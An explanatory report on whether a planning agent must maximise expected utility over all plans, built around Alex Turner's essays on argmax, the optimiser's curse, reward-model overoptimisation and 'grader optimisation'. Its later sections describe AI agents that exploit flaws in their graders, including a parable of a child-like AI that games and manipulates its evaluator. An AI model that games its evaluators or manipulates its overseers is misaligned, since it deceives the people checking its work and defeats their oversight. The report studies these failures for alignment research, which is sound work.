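# Values and planning: must an agent that plans maximise expected utility over all plans?

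## What planning, values and expected utility mean in this dispute

To plan is to work out where a course of action would lead before taking it. The best-known theory of how to choose between plans is expected utility theory, an account of rational choice under uncertainty that philosophers and economists share. Under this theory, an agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it would be, weights each number by how likely the outcome is, and takes the option with the highest average. Some writers on artificial intelligence also treat this as a description of how any capable planner works internally. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), disputed that description in three essays in late 2022. He suspected that some readers would ask what else a smart agent could be doing, if not optimising expected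 utility over all possible plans.

According to LessWrong's *Expected utility*, a reference page on a forum that has hosted much of this argument, a rational decision maker takes the action with the greatest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan in nearly the same words. That entry treats the theory as normative, a standard for how people should decide, and adds that classical economics often uses it to describe how people do decide. Neither use specifies how a person reaches a choice, which is what Turner and his imagined reader disagree about, and two people can make the same choices by quite different processes.

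### One free Saturday

Anna is free on Saturday, and her brother is in town. She can think of three ways to spend the day with him: a walk along the coast, a film, or a long lunch cooked together at home. Each is a plan, meaning a course of action that she can represent and assess before she carries it out.

To assess a plan, Anna has to predict what it would lead to. The part of an agent that makes these predictions is its world model. Anna's includes a forecast (a 40% chance of rain) and some knowledge of what rain does to a coastal path. Her utilities are her rough ratings, from 0 to 10, of how good each outcome would be for the two of them.

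| Plan | Utility if dry (60%) | Utility if wet (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal walk | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Film | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Lunch at home | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The last column holds the expected utility of each plan. For a plan p with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the formula is:

EU(p) = P(o₁ | p) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | p) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | p) × U(oₙ)

Here P(o₁ | p) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent carries out plan p, and U(o₁) is the utility of that outcome. LibreTexts' *Probability and Decision Making Value and Utility*, part of an online textbook, gives the same sum for a wager, but with "value" in place of utility. For the walk, the sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. The walk offers the best single outcome of the day, but its expected utility is lower than lunch's because rain is fairly likely and would ruin it.

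Predictions and utilities are separate inputs to this sum. If the chance of rain fell to 20%, the walk's expected utility would rise to 8.2 and exceed lunch's, even though Anna's tastes had not changed. The two plans tie when the chance of rain is one in three, and the film is never the best plan, whatever the weather.

A grader is any procedure that takes a plan and returns a rating. Anna's sum is a grader, and so is her gut feeling about each plan, or her brother if he rates each plan out of ten. A grader can be part of the agent or separate from it, and its ratings may be good or bad guides to how the day would go.

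Argmax is the operation of picking the option with the highest rating from a set. (The maximum of Anna's ratings is a number, 7.0. The argmax is a plan, lunch at home.) In symbols, an agent that picks this way takes

p* = argmax G(p), for p in S

where G is the grader and S is the set of plans it compares. Much of the dispute turns on S. Anna's S has three members. The set of all plans open to her, her plan space, is vastly larger. Suppose that each of the next twelve hours offered ten things to do. That would make 10¹² plans, a trillion, for one day, and a trillion trillion for a day twice as long. Plan space grows exponentially with the number of steps, and no one lists it before breakfast.

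Brute-force plan search is argmax with S set to the whole of plan space. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (the first of Turner's essays, written with Garrett Baker) sketched it in a few lines of code. The program collects every plan its generator can produce into a list, then passes the list and a grader to an argmax function. The function goes through the plans one at a time, predicting the consequences of each in order to rate it. Anna's procedure works the same way, with a much shorter list of plans.

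The two sides use the word "value" differently. In the textbook calculation of expected utility, a value is a number assigned to an outcome. For Turner, a value is something inside the agent that influences its decisions towards some kind of result in a range of situations. Anna values her brother's company in Turner's sense if the prospect of it pulls her towards some plans and away from others. She could value it in this sense without having a number for every way a Saturday might turn out.

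### How little a planner needs

An agent doesn't need a table like Anna's to count as a planner, at least on the definition Joseph Carlsmith proposed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to pick out the AI systems for which worries about power-seeking make sense. He wrote that a system engages in "agentic planning" if it makes and carries out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives.

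That definition mentions neither utility nor "all plans". Carlsmith left utility out on purpose, to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation, and he put "maximizing expected utility" on a list of things he was not assuming about planners. The list also includes having an explicit objective function (a formula inside the planner that scores outcomes). A planner's objectives need not be simple or constant across circumstances, and it need not plan all the time.

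Carlsmith's model case is familiar human thinking, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He observes that people tend to picture the thinker as having a model of which actions cause which outcomes, and as selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which may be complicated. This picture therefore includes a grader of some kind. But an outcome can rate highly without rating highest, and the definition doesn't specify how many plans the thinker must consider.

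Carlsmith also doesn't specify what mechanism an agentic planner must have. Whether people really think in those two parts is disputed, but for his purposes they only need to do something close enough for the picture to predict their behaviour, at least sometimes. By that standard he counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, three programs that play board games, as agentic planners, along with various self-driving cars as far as he understands them. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. He left some cases open, such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft*. It carries out long and flexible strategies, but he was unsure how far it acts in light of their long-term consequences. A system that merely writes an excellent business plan when prompted does not qualify, because it is not using the plan to choose what to do.

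In an essay of February 2025, Carlsmith describes an agentic planner as one that can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them using criteria, which he calls its motivations, and execute them. He notes that an AI's search can leave out plans it would have liked had it considered them, so a planner in this sense need not search all plans by brute force. He also distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, since a language model might be capable of some planning but produce its output in another way.

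Other definitions are closer to maximisation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. The word "best" implies a comparison, which Carlsmith's wording does not, but it doesn't specify which options are compared. Anna, for example, believes that lunch is the best of her three plans but has no opinion about the trillion others.

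### Three meanings of "maximises expected utility"

Someone who says that Anna maximises expected utility could be making a claim about her behaviour, about her method or about her motive.

The behavioural claim is that an observer can find some set of probabilities and utilities on which each option the agent takes has the highest expected utility of those available to her. This fits the way philosophers usually present decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory is as much about beliefs and desires as about choice, and is concerned with how these attitudes cohere. That makes it a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside what the agent ought to want. Coherence arguments support the behavioural claim because they hold that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else accept avoidable losses. The claim is also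 easy to satisfy when there is little evidence, since an observer can fit any single choice by assigning a utility of one to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else.

The claim about method is that Anna's thinking contains a procedure that calculates expected utilities and looks for the highest. We could confirm this only by examining the algorithm she uses.

The claim about motive is that she wants a plan with a high rating, and that the day with her brother matters to her only so far as it affects that rating. On this reading, she is not using the ratings to find a good day with him.

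Anna's brother Tom shows how the behavioural claim can be true while the claim about method is false. Unlike Anna, he has never calculated an expected utility. He follows a family rule for free Saturdays, which is to walk if the chance of rain is under one in three and otherwise stay in and cook. For every possible forecast, that rule picks a plan that would also come top in Anna's table. An observer who saw only their Saturdays could describe both of them as maximising the same expected utility over the same three plans.

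Anna's case shows how the claim about method can be true while the claim about motive is false. Suppose she mistakenly gives a nine to anything with a sea view. A four-hour coach tour of the cliffs then comes top of her table, although she knows it would bore them both. Once she notices, she removes the nine and does the sum again. She searches for the highest expected utility both before and after the correction, but she never wanted the nine itself. Someone who wanted high ratings for their own sake would book the coach tour and would have no reason to regard the flaw as a flaw. Turner calls that motive grader optimisation and distinguishes it from merely using a grader, which is what Anna does.

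The claims don't imply each other in the other direction either. A person could want only a highly rated plan but be too lazy to search for the top one, and so book the first that scored a nine. And if Anna's scores changed with her mood, she could do her sum faithfully every week and still make choices over a year that no single set of utilities would fit.

The question Turner raises on his readers' behalf is mainly about method, because it concerns a search for the plan with the highest expected utility. It also adds a large requirement, that the search cover *all possible* plans. Evidence that an agent's choices look consistent from outside bears on the behavioural claim but doesn't show what method the agent uses. Much human deciding plainly consists of comparing a handful of options and taking the best. Evidence that an agent does this supports a claim about method, but not the claim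 that it searches all possible plans.

### Four questions to ask of any planner

Four questions help to keep these claims apart when the agent is less familiar than Anna.

1. Where do its candidate plans come from?
2. What rates them?
3. What does the agent want?
4. What goes wrong as it gets smarter?

The textbook calculation starts from a list of options that someone has already drawn up, so the question about candidates is easy to skip. The commenter who wrote out brute-force search as code saw a major problem here. An agent of that design considers what would happen if it ran a particular plan, but never what would happen if it generated its plans by a particular method. Anna's three candidates came from memory and from what is near her house, and how she came by them shaped her Saturday more than the arithmetic did. Rating and wanting need separate questions because Anna's grader gave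 the coach tour a nine even though she did not want it.

Anna could get smarter in several ways, which carry different risks. With a better world model, she would be wrong about rain less often. Comparing more candidates might help her find a better day, but it would also worsen the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. If she understood her own scoring better, she could correct its flaws or, if high scores were what she wanted, exploit them.

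This report tests the opening question on nine kinds of mind. Six are idealisations or proposals: an agent that rates every possible plan and takes the best, an agent that wants its plans to be rated highly, an agent whose values are learned influences on its thinking, an agent designed to optimise less, an agent whose preferences have gaps, and a mind that uses all its intelligence to pursue one fixed goal. The other three exist: the human brain, game-playing programs, and language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a text-generating model to decide what to do next.

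## An agent that rates every possible plan and takes the best

An agent that plans by brute force doesn't need to think of good plans, because it considers every possible plan. A single grader rates them all and the agent carries out the one rated highest, so it wants nothing apart from what the grader measures.

With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ plans of fifty steps. A computer that rated a billion billion plans per second would need about 10³² seconds to finish, which is more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. So no one could build this agent for any interesting task. Theorists use it as an ideal of perfect planning and treat real planners as better or worse approximations to it.

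### AIXI

The best-known formal version of the ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built from two older theories in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Sequential decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known. Solomonoff induction covers how to predict a sequence without knowing in advance what produces it. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

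AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, a, and receives a percept, e, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward, r. (Reward here is something the agent perceives and by definition tries to collect, whereas in most of this dispute the word means a training signal.) For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, and leaving out any discounting of later rewards, the rule for the first action is:

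a\* = argmax(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [r₁ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The brackets after each operation show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last term, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the world model. It gives the probability of a series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions, and it is itself a weighted sum:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ(ν) w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

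Each ν (nu) is one hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and w(ν) is the weight that AIXI gives it before any experience. The hypotheses include every environment whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits the choice of weights to two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so every weight is above zero. Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so simpler environments get more weight. As percepts come in, AIXI relies less on the hypotheses that predicted them badly.

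The sum in square brackets is the total reward in one possible future. Each Σ averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each max assumes that the agent will then make the best available choice. Because the two alternate, AIXI can consider plans with branches, such as walking along the coast but turning into a café if it rains. There are far more branching plans than fixed sequences of actions. With ten actions to choose from in each cycle and two possible percepts after each action, five cycles would allow 100,000 fixed sequences and 10³¹ branching plans.

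According to Hutter's 2003 paper, AIXI's major drawback is that no computer can calculate it. This is mainly because ξ sums over infinitely many hypotheses. Some of them correspond to programs that may run forever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify those programs. A computer can approach the value of ξ from below, but it can't work out how close it is. The size of plan space adds to the difficulty, but a search through finitely many plans would eventually end.

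*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable. This means that no program can give a series of answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, even if no one needs to know when it has settled. One obstacle is ties. Either of two equally good actions will do, but it is very hard to find out whether their values are exactly equal. The other is that the usual definition of value for an agent with an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter avoided the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin, ε, of the best, and the second by defining value differently. The resulting agent is limit computable. So even with unlimited time, asking for the best plan differs sharply from asking for one that is almost as good.

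Cruder approximations of AIXI have run on real computers. Hutter's 2012 overview describes one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker (a much simplified poker game) by trial and error, without being given the rules. However, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Turner cites with approval, argues that AIXI is brute-force search, which is different from intelligence and only looks the same in the infinite limit.

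### Why one more option seems harmless

The ideal is appealing even without the mathematics. Suppose Anna has rated her three plans for Saturday, and a friend offers to rate a fourth without taking any of her time or effort. If it is worse than lunch at home, her best plan so far, she can ignore it, and if it is better, she gains. It seems she should accept, and the same reasoning applies to a fifth plan and a trillionth. On this view, real planners stop early only because thinking takes time. Wei Dai, a commenter on Turner's first essay, added that an AI that gave up argmax would lose out to one that kept it.

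Turner accepts the reasoning for everyday plans. It holds for ratings, because adding plans to a list can't lower its highest rating. But Anna cares about how Saturday goes, and the rating is only an estimate of that.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when people take such estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high.

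*Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero. The estimate of each option's value has a normally distributed error (one that follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) reproduces a textbook passage in which the expected disappointment rises to about two with thirty options.

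The curse is weaker when some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, gave new figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. At a distance of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, they are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper reported the 0.54 figure as only 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

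Planning is closer to this second case, since plans differ a good deal in how well they would turn out. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a plan's true value and the grader's error. Suppose also that true values and errors are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

The winner then has an expected rating of about 1.6 among 5 plans, 3.5 among 100, and 6.9 among a million. Since true values and errors vary equally, each contributes half of a high rating on average, so the winners' expected true values are about 0.8, 1.8 and 3.4. On average, the winner of a million plans is overrated by 3.4, compared with 0.8 for the winner of five, but it is also a much better plan. Under these assumptions, the agent should widen its search even though this makes the curse worse.

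### One plan in a million

Now suppose that one plan in every million, picked without regard to its true value, has some feature that makes the grader's error exactly +100. All the other errors stay as they were.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is badly overrated | True value of the winner before the change | True value of the winner after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
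| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

An agent that compares five plans will almost certainly not encounter a badly overrated one. An agent that compares ten million will find about ten, and it will choose the best of those, because no other plan is rated anywhere near 100. The chosen plan will have a true value of about 1.5, which is worse than the agent would have found by rating only a hundred plans.

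The example is also mild, because the overrated plans are no worse than average. If whatever caused the grader's errors also did damage, so that these plans had a true value of −50, the agent with the widest search would get −50 nearly every time.

The average error rises by only 0.0001. Someone who checked the grader on a thousand random plans would have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The change is in the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Normal errors are light-tailed, which is why a wider search helped at first. The altered grader isn't strictly heavy-tailed, since its errors stop near 100, but it behaves as if it were over the range that matters here.

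Whether a very high rating can be trusted also depends on the plans' true values. If one honest plan in a million really were worth 100, a rating of 100 would often be right. Choosing the top-rated plan is dangerous when the errors in the ratings can be more extreme than the true values.

In Turner's view, this is why the curse is tolerable for people. He gives the example of choosing one of three research projects for the next month. If he were grumpy when he thought about the second one, he might wrongly pass it over. But he expects such errors to be small and not fatal.

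### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. Before looking at the ratings, the decision maker writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values, along with an estimate of how accurate the ratings are. Bayes' rule then combines these with each rating to give a corrected estimate. If the prior has a mean of zero, and both the true values and the errors are normal, the correction is:

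corrected estimate = rating × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the original example both are one, so the agent halves every rating, and the million-plan winner falls from 6.9 to its true expected value of 3.4.

Halving every rating leaves the order unchanged, so here the agent picks the same plan but expects less from it. The correction can change the choice when some ratings are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* offered readers a choice of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box had a reliable label that read 50. The other nine had very noisy labels, the highest of which read 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine, so the box marked 50 was the best choice, even though another was marked 60.

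Another commenter objected that the corrected numbers are just new estimates, so choosing the highest would bring the curse back. Smith and Winkler replied that the decision maker knows the ratings but not the true values when she chooses, so she needs estimates that are right on average given those ratings. The corrected estimates meet this condition, and picking the highest causes no further disappointment, provided that the prior is correct.

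This correction works only if the agent has the right prior over its grader's errors. Suppose the agent with ten million plans still believes that all errors are normal with a variance of one. It sees a top rating of about 101.5 and halves it to about 51. It also halves the best rating unaffected by the flaw, from 7.5 to 3.7, so it still picks the overrated plan. An agent that knew about the flaw would recognise that a rating of 101.5 could only be an error of 100 plus a true value of 1.5, and it would choose the plan rated 7.5. The right prior therefore removes the problem completely, but to have that prior, the agent must know what kinds of large error its grader makes. If it is wrong about that for even a tiny share of plans, a wide enough search will find them.

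One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this by treating the options as members of a group and pulling extreme estimates towards the group's average. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one by the blog's author both used this method. It works well when there are many comparable options and the errors are of a familiar kind, but a sample of ordinary plans reveals little about a flaw that shows up once in a million plans. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which is about choosing charities to fund, argues that the proposed Bayesian fixes are often unrealistic where the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. Brute-force search over real-world plans looks like a strong case of this, because most of the plans it rates would be unlike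 anything anyone has tried.

### Measuring the effect in language models

The size of the errors in these examples is an assumption. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of selecting answers with a real grader in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The grader was a reward model, a neural network that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models, so it matters how far they can raise the ratings before the answers stop improving.

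Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its ratings the gold standard. They had it label about 100,000 comparisons, then trained the graders under test on those labels. These graders were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers could look up the gold score of any answer, so they could see when a grader's rating diverged from the "true" value.

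One of their two methods was best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, the grader rates each one, and the procedure keeps the top answer. This is argmax over n answers from a model that already writes sensible ones, not over all possible strings. The other method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its answers get higher ratings.

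To put both methods on one scale, the researchers measured how far each had moved the distribution of answers from the language model's original one. Their measure was d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the value they used. Best of 100 gives a d of about 1.9, and best of 60,000, the largest they tried, gives about 3.2. The curves that fitted the gold scores were:

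- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the grader and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting point at α/β. The grader's own rating continues to rise after the peak. The peak was higher for larger graders and for graders trained on more data. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

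The fall in the gold score is important because normal errors independent of the true value, like those in the first version of the worked example, would have slowed the score's rise but never reversed it. So these graders' errors must have had heavier tails or been more common among bad answers. The experiment is limited because its gold standard was a reward model rather than a person, and its language models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, now several generations old. The constants won't carry over to current systems, though the shape of the curve might.

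In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training that penalises a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They proved that if a grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty leads to better and better results. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach arbitrarily high ratings while being no more useful than when it started. Their measurements of some existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring, but the first result also requires errors to be independent of true value, which the measurements don't establish.

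Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can perform optimally when n is well chosen and the language model produces good answers often enough, but that it does worse when n is too large. They also designed an alternative that allows for uncertainty about the grader and doesn't get worse as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found that results from a broad class of selection methods likewise improve and then decline as the methods select more strongly for high scores. They proposed a way to tune the strength of selection to keep results near their peak.

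### "Argmax is a trap"

Turner called argmax a trap in 2022, arguing that a search over all plans would almost certainly run into the worst of these errors. His running example is an AI whose job is to make diamonds. If the agent can do many different things at each step, and can plan far enough ahead for something interesting to happen, its plan space will include adversarial inputs, which are plans that get high ratings by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Turner thinks such a plan probably exists for any simple grader that someone could write down.

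Turner tries this out on some ambitious graders. One is a group of people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce, then give their final number as its rating. People can be manipulated, so he expects the plans to include a long series of commands that would impair everyone who studied it and lead them to stop early and write down a huge number. Another grader is a program that predicts the state of the world a century later and counts the diamonds. The winning plan might pile up diamonds for that one moment, exploit a mistake in the prediction, or produce something that the program wrongly counts as diamond.

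An obvious response is to add a check for suspicious plans, so that the grader gives the lowest possible rating to any plan that sets off an alarm. Turner answered that the alarm is then part of the grader, and the grader as a whole still has to be right about every plan. Wei Dai imagined himself as the evaluator. He would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers, and if he still wasn't sure he could judge a plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust, which no one knows how to guarantee.

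Turner says that these plans probably exist, though no one has proved it. His claim is plausible because the space of plans is so large. If a grader were badly wrong about only one plan in 10⁴⁰, a space of 10⁵⁰ plans would still contain ten billion such mistakes, and a brute-force search would look at every one. Making the agent smarter doesn't help unless the grader improves too. A longer planning horizon adds more plans that the grader could misjudge.

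The conclusion is about search over every possible plan. It doesn't imply that Anna should stop comparing her three plans, or that every agent with a grader will end up with a plan that fools the grader. The brute-force planner finds the grader's flaws because it rates every plan, without specifically looking for them. The agent that Turner calls evaluation-child would look for them, because it wants high ratings for their own sake.

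### A grader that approves one listed plan

One reader wrote to Turner that his argument seemed to prove too much. A grader could give a score of one to a single plan, sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one very specific way, and zero to every other plan. An agent that ran argmax over all plans with this grader would sit down and chew gum as specified, so it would be completely safe even though it considers every plan.

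Turner agreed and said that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had raised a similar point some months earlier. A grader like this can't be fooled, because it only checks whether a plan is on the list. But the agent is no more capable than whoever wrote the list, because that person had already done all the planning.

He then offered a narrower claim as his best current guess. We don't know how to design an argmax agent that searches over real-world plans and picks one that does what we wanted but that we couldn't have specified ourselves. The claim covers tasks such as making ten diamonds or picking five flowers. If the grader has to recognise good outcomes that its designers couldn't have brought about themselves, it has to make judgements that a wide search can exploit.

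The restriction to the real world matters because some graders outside it can't be fooled. A correct checker of formal proofs makes no errors about whether a proof is valid, so a search through every possible proof up to a given length would not fool it, even if the search found a proof that no human could have. The rating of a plan to pick flowers, however, depends on a prediction about the world, and no one has a checker that is right about every such prediction. Turner grants that there could be graders that are safe to maximise over every plan, but he doesn't think anyone will find one.

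## An agent that wants its plans to be rated highly

An agent that wants high ratings can find its grader's mistakes without searching every plan. It can study how the grader works, figure out what would make a rating too high, and write a plan to match. Comparing only a few plans keeps an ordinary planner fairly safe from rare errors, but it doesn't protect this agent, which writes its few plans to exploit those errors.

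Turner calls this motive grader optimisation. He was criticising a common way of sketching a safe AI, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. To get diamonds, for example, the designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train the actor to want plans with the highest possible rating. Turner objects that both steps could succeed and still produce an agent that cares about the grader's estimates rather than about diamonds.

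### What counts as grader optimisation

On 26 December 2022, Turner added a note to the first of his essays clarifying that he meant optimisation in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity the actor optimises, not all optimisation that includes a grader. Anna would fit that description only if her one goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that she would score highest.

G(p) is the rating that the grader gives plan p, and D(p) is the number of diamonds the plan would produce. A grader optimiser prefers plans with a higher expected G(p), while an agent that values diamonds prefers plans with a higher expected D(p). Each agent forms its expectations using its own world model, and the two behave alike as long as those expectations rank the available plans in the same order.

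Training an agent by reward doesn't necessarily make it a grader optimiser, because that term describes what the agent wants, not how it was trained. Suppose a trainer watches a robot bump around a room and gives it +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The +1 changes the robot's internal workings so that whatever led to the touch becomes more likely. The trainer is using a grader, but the robot may end up wanting diamonds, the +1, or something else that happened to go with both.

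A grader optimiser can exploit its grader without tampering with it. In Turner's example, a plan's grade is how highly Albert Einstein would rate it if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so no one can bribe or drug him, but an agent could still look for a plan that would have fooled him. The researcher Daniel Dewey had discussed a fix for tampering, in which the agent uses its reward-calculating box to evaluate imagined futures, instead of predicting what the box will later output. The agent then has no reason to prefer a future in which someone has broken into the box, because the current box evaluates that future. This fix doesn't help with grader optimisation, where the agent looks for a future that the intact box will rate too highly.

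Turner ended his second essay with a quiz about a man called Bill. In one scenario, Bill finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, spends a few more seconds on other ideas, and decides not to think for longer because the trail would go cold. In the other, Bill lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and has taken up neuroscience to deceive himself better. The second Bill is a grader optimiser. The first is not, because although he rates his options as he plans, he wants his diamonds back.

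### Evaluation-child

Turner's parable about this motive begins with a mother whose son has been messing about at school. She wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can somehow choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which would make him "value-child". Or she could make him care, extremely strongly, about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, which would make him "evaluation-child".

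Each day, evaluation-child tests his plans on a mental model of his mother. The model predicts a plan's consequences, gives the plan one score for hard work and another for behaviour, and adds them up. He chooses the highest-scoring plan he can think of. As long as his mother is smarter than he is, he studies and behaves well, much as value-child does.

As he gets a little smarter, he understands his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she marks plans that put her son near the teacher slightly higher than she should. He starts to work a bit less and spend more time around the gym.

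Later his behaviour no longer has anything to do with schoolwork. He analyses the evaluation procedure itself and sketches it as a computer program. Perhaps he discovers that if he writes a strange string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million, where honest schoolwork gets an eight or a nine. Once he is superintelligent, he could recite an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can represent. He could also use the school's computers to build another superintelligence designed to persuade his mother to give a high mark.

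Turner resists describing the problem as a goal that came out slightly wrong, because the mother got exactly the child she asked for. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink and one who prefers white. Their goals differ, but he expects both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He doesn't expect an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making to do the same, however carefully someone chose the evaluator.

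### Proposals with this structure

Turner thought his argument ruled out several existing proposals for safe AI, including one by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano describes his proposal in *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital. Most thinking about AI safety had focused on how to give goal-directed machines agreeable goals, but Christiano wanted an alternative to goal-directed behaviour. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

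Christiano designed Arthur to have no direct incentive to change how Hugh rates things. To adapt one of his examples, suppose Hugh would rate flattery at 0.5 and useful advice at 0.6, but flattery would put him in a mood to add 0.2 to every rating. An agent that wanted the highest rating Hugh actually gives would flatter him and get 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood, either 0.5 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.8, so he gives the advice. This requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur didn't take. Christiano acknowledged that someone who displaced Hugh could still "approve" of the actions that had helped to displace him.

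This removes one motive for manipulation, but Arthur still picks whatever action Hugh would rate highest, so he gains from any action that Hugh would misjudge. Christiano expected little trouble if Arthur was smarter than Hugh realised. Arthur couldn't use all his intelligence to devise excellent plans, but Christiano thought experiments could fix that. He expected no surprising failures, whereas Turner predicted them.

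How bad the adversarial actions would be depends on how many actions Arthur can choose from. He searches over single actions, which are exponentially fewer than plans, and Turner thought a small set of actions would cause little trouble. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expected a smart Arthur to find seriously adversarial ones. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 300 words.

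Approval-based amplification replaces Hugh with an amplified overseer, such as a person helped by many AI assistants. Turner's argument applies if the trained agent ultimately wants that overseer's ratings. It also applies to some kinds of indirect normativity, which gives an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. An AI is a grader optimiser if it searches for plans that an idealised, superintelligent humanity would rate highly, but not if it works out which program such a humanity would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. Turner gave the second approach almost no chance of working in time.

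One commenter doubted that the second design was any safer, arguing that the idealised humanity could give a rating of one to the plan "run the recommended program, then shut down" and zero to everything else, leaving nothing to exploit. Turner called this a good point and tentatively replied that this would work if the grader only has to compare two pieces of text, but not if it has to understand what a submitted program would do.

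### Could anyone secure the grader?

One could try to make the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so a grader that stays slightly ahead might be enough. Christiano's broader programme was similar, starting with a human overseer and a weak AI that improve together. Turner answered that judging a plan is no longer easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the grader works and writes plans to exploit it.

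Another reader suggested using many graders with different training and information, and choosing plans they agree on, but suspected that a superintelligence could still fool them. Turner objected that none of the graders embodies the goal, so the actor is still trying to trick each one.

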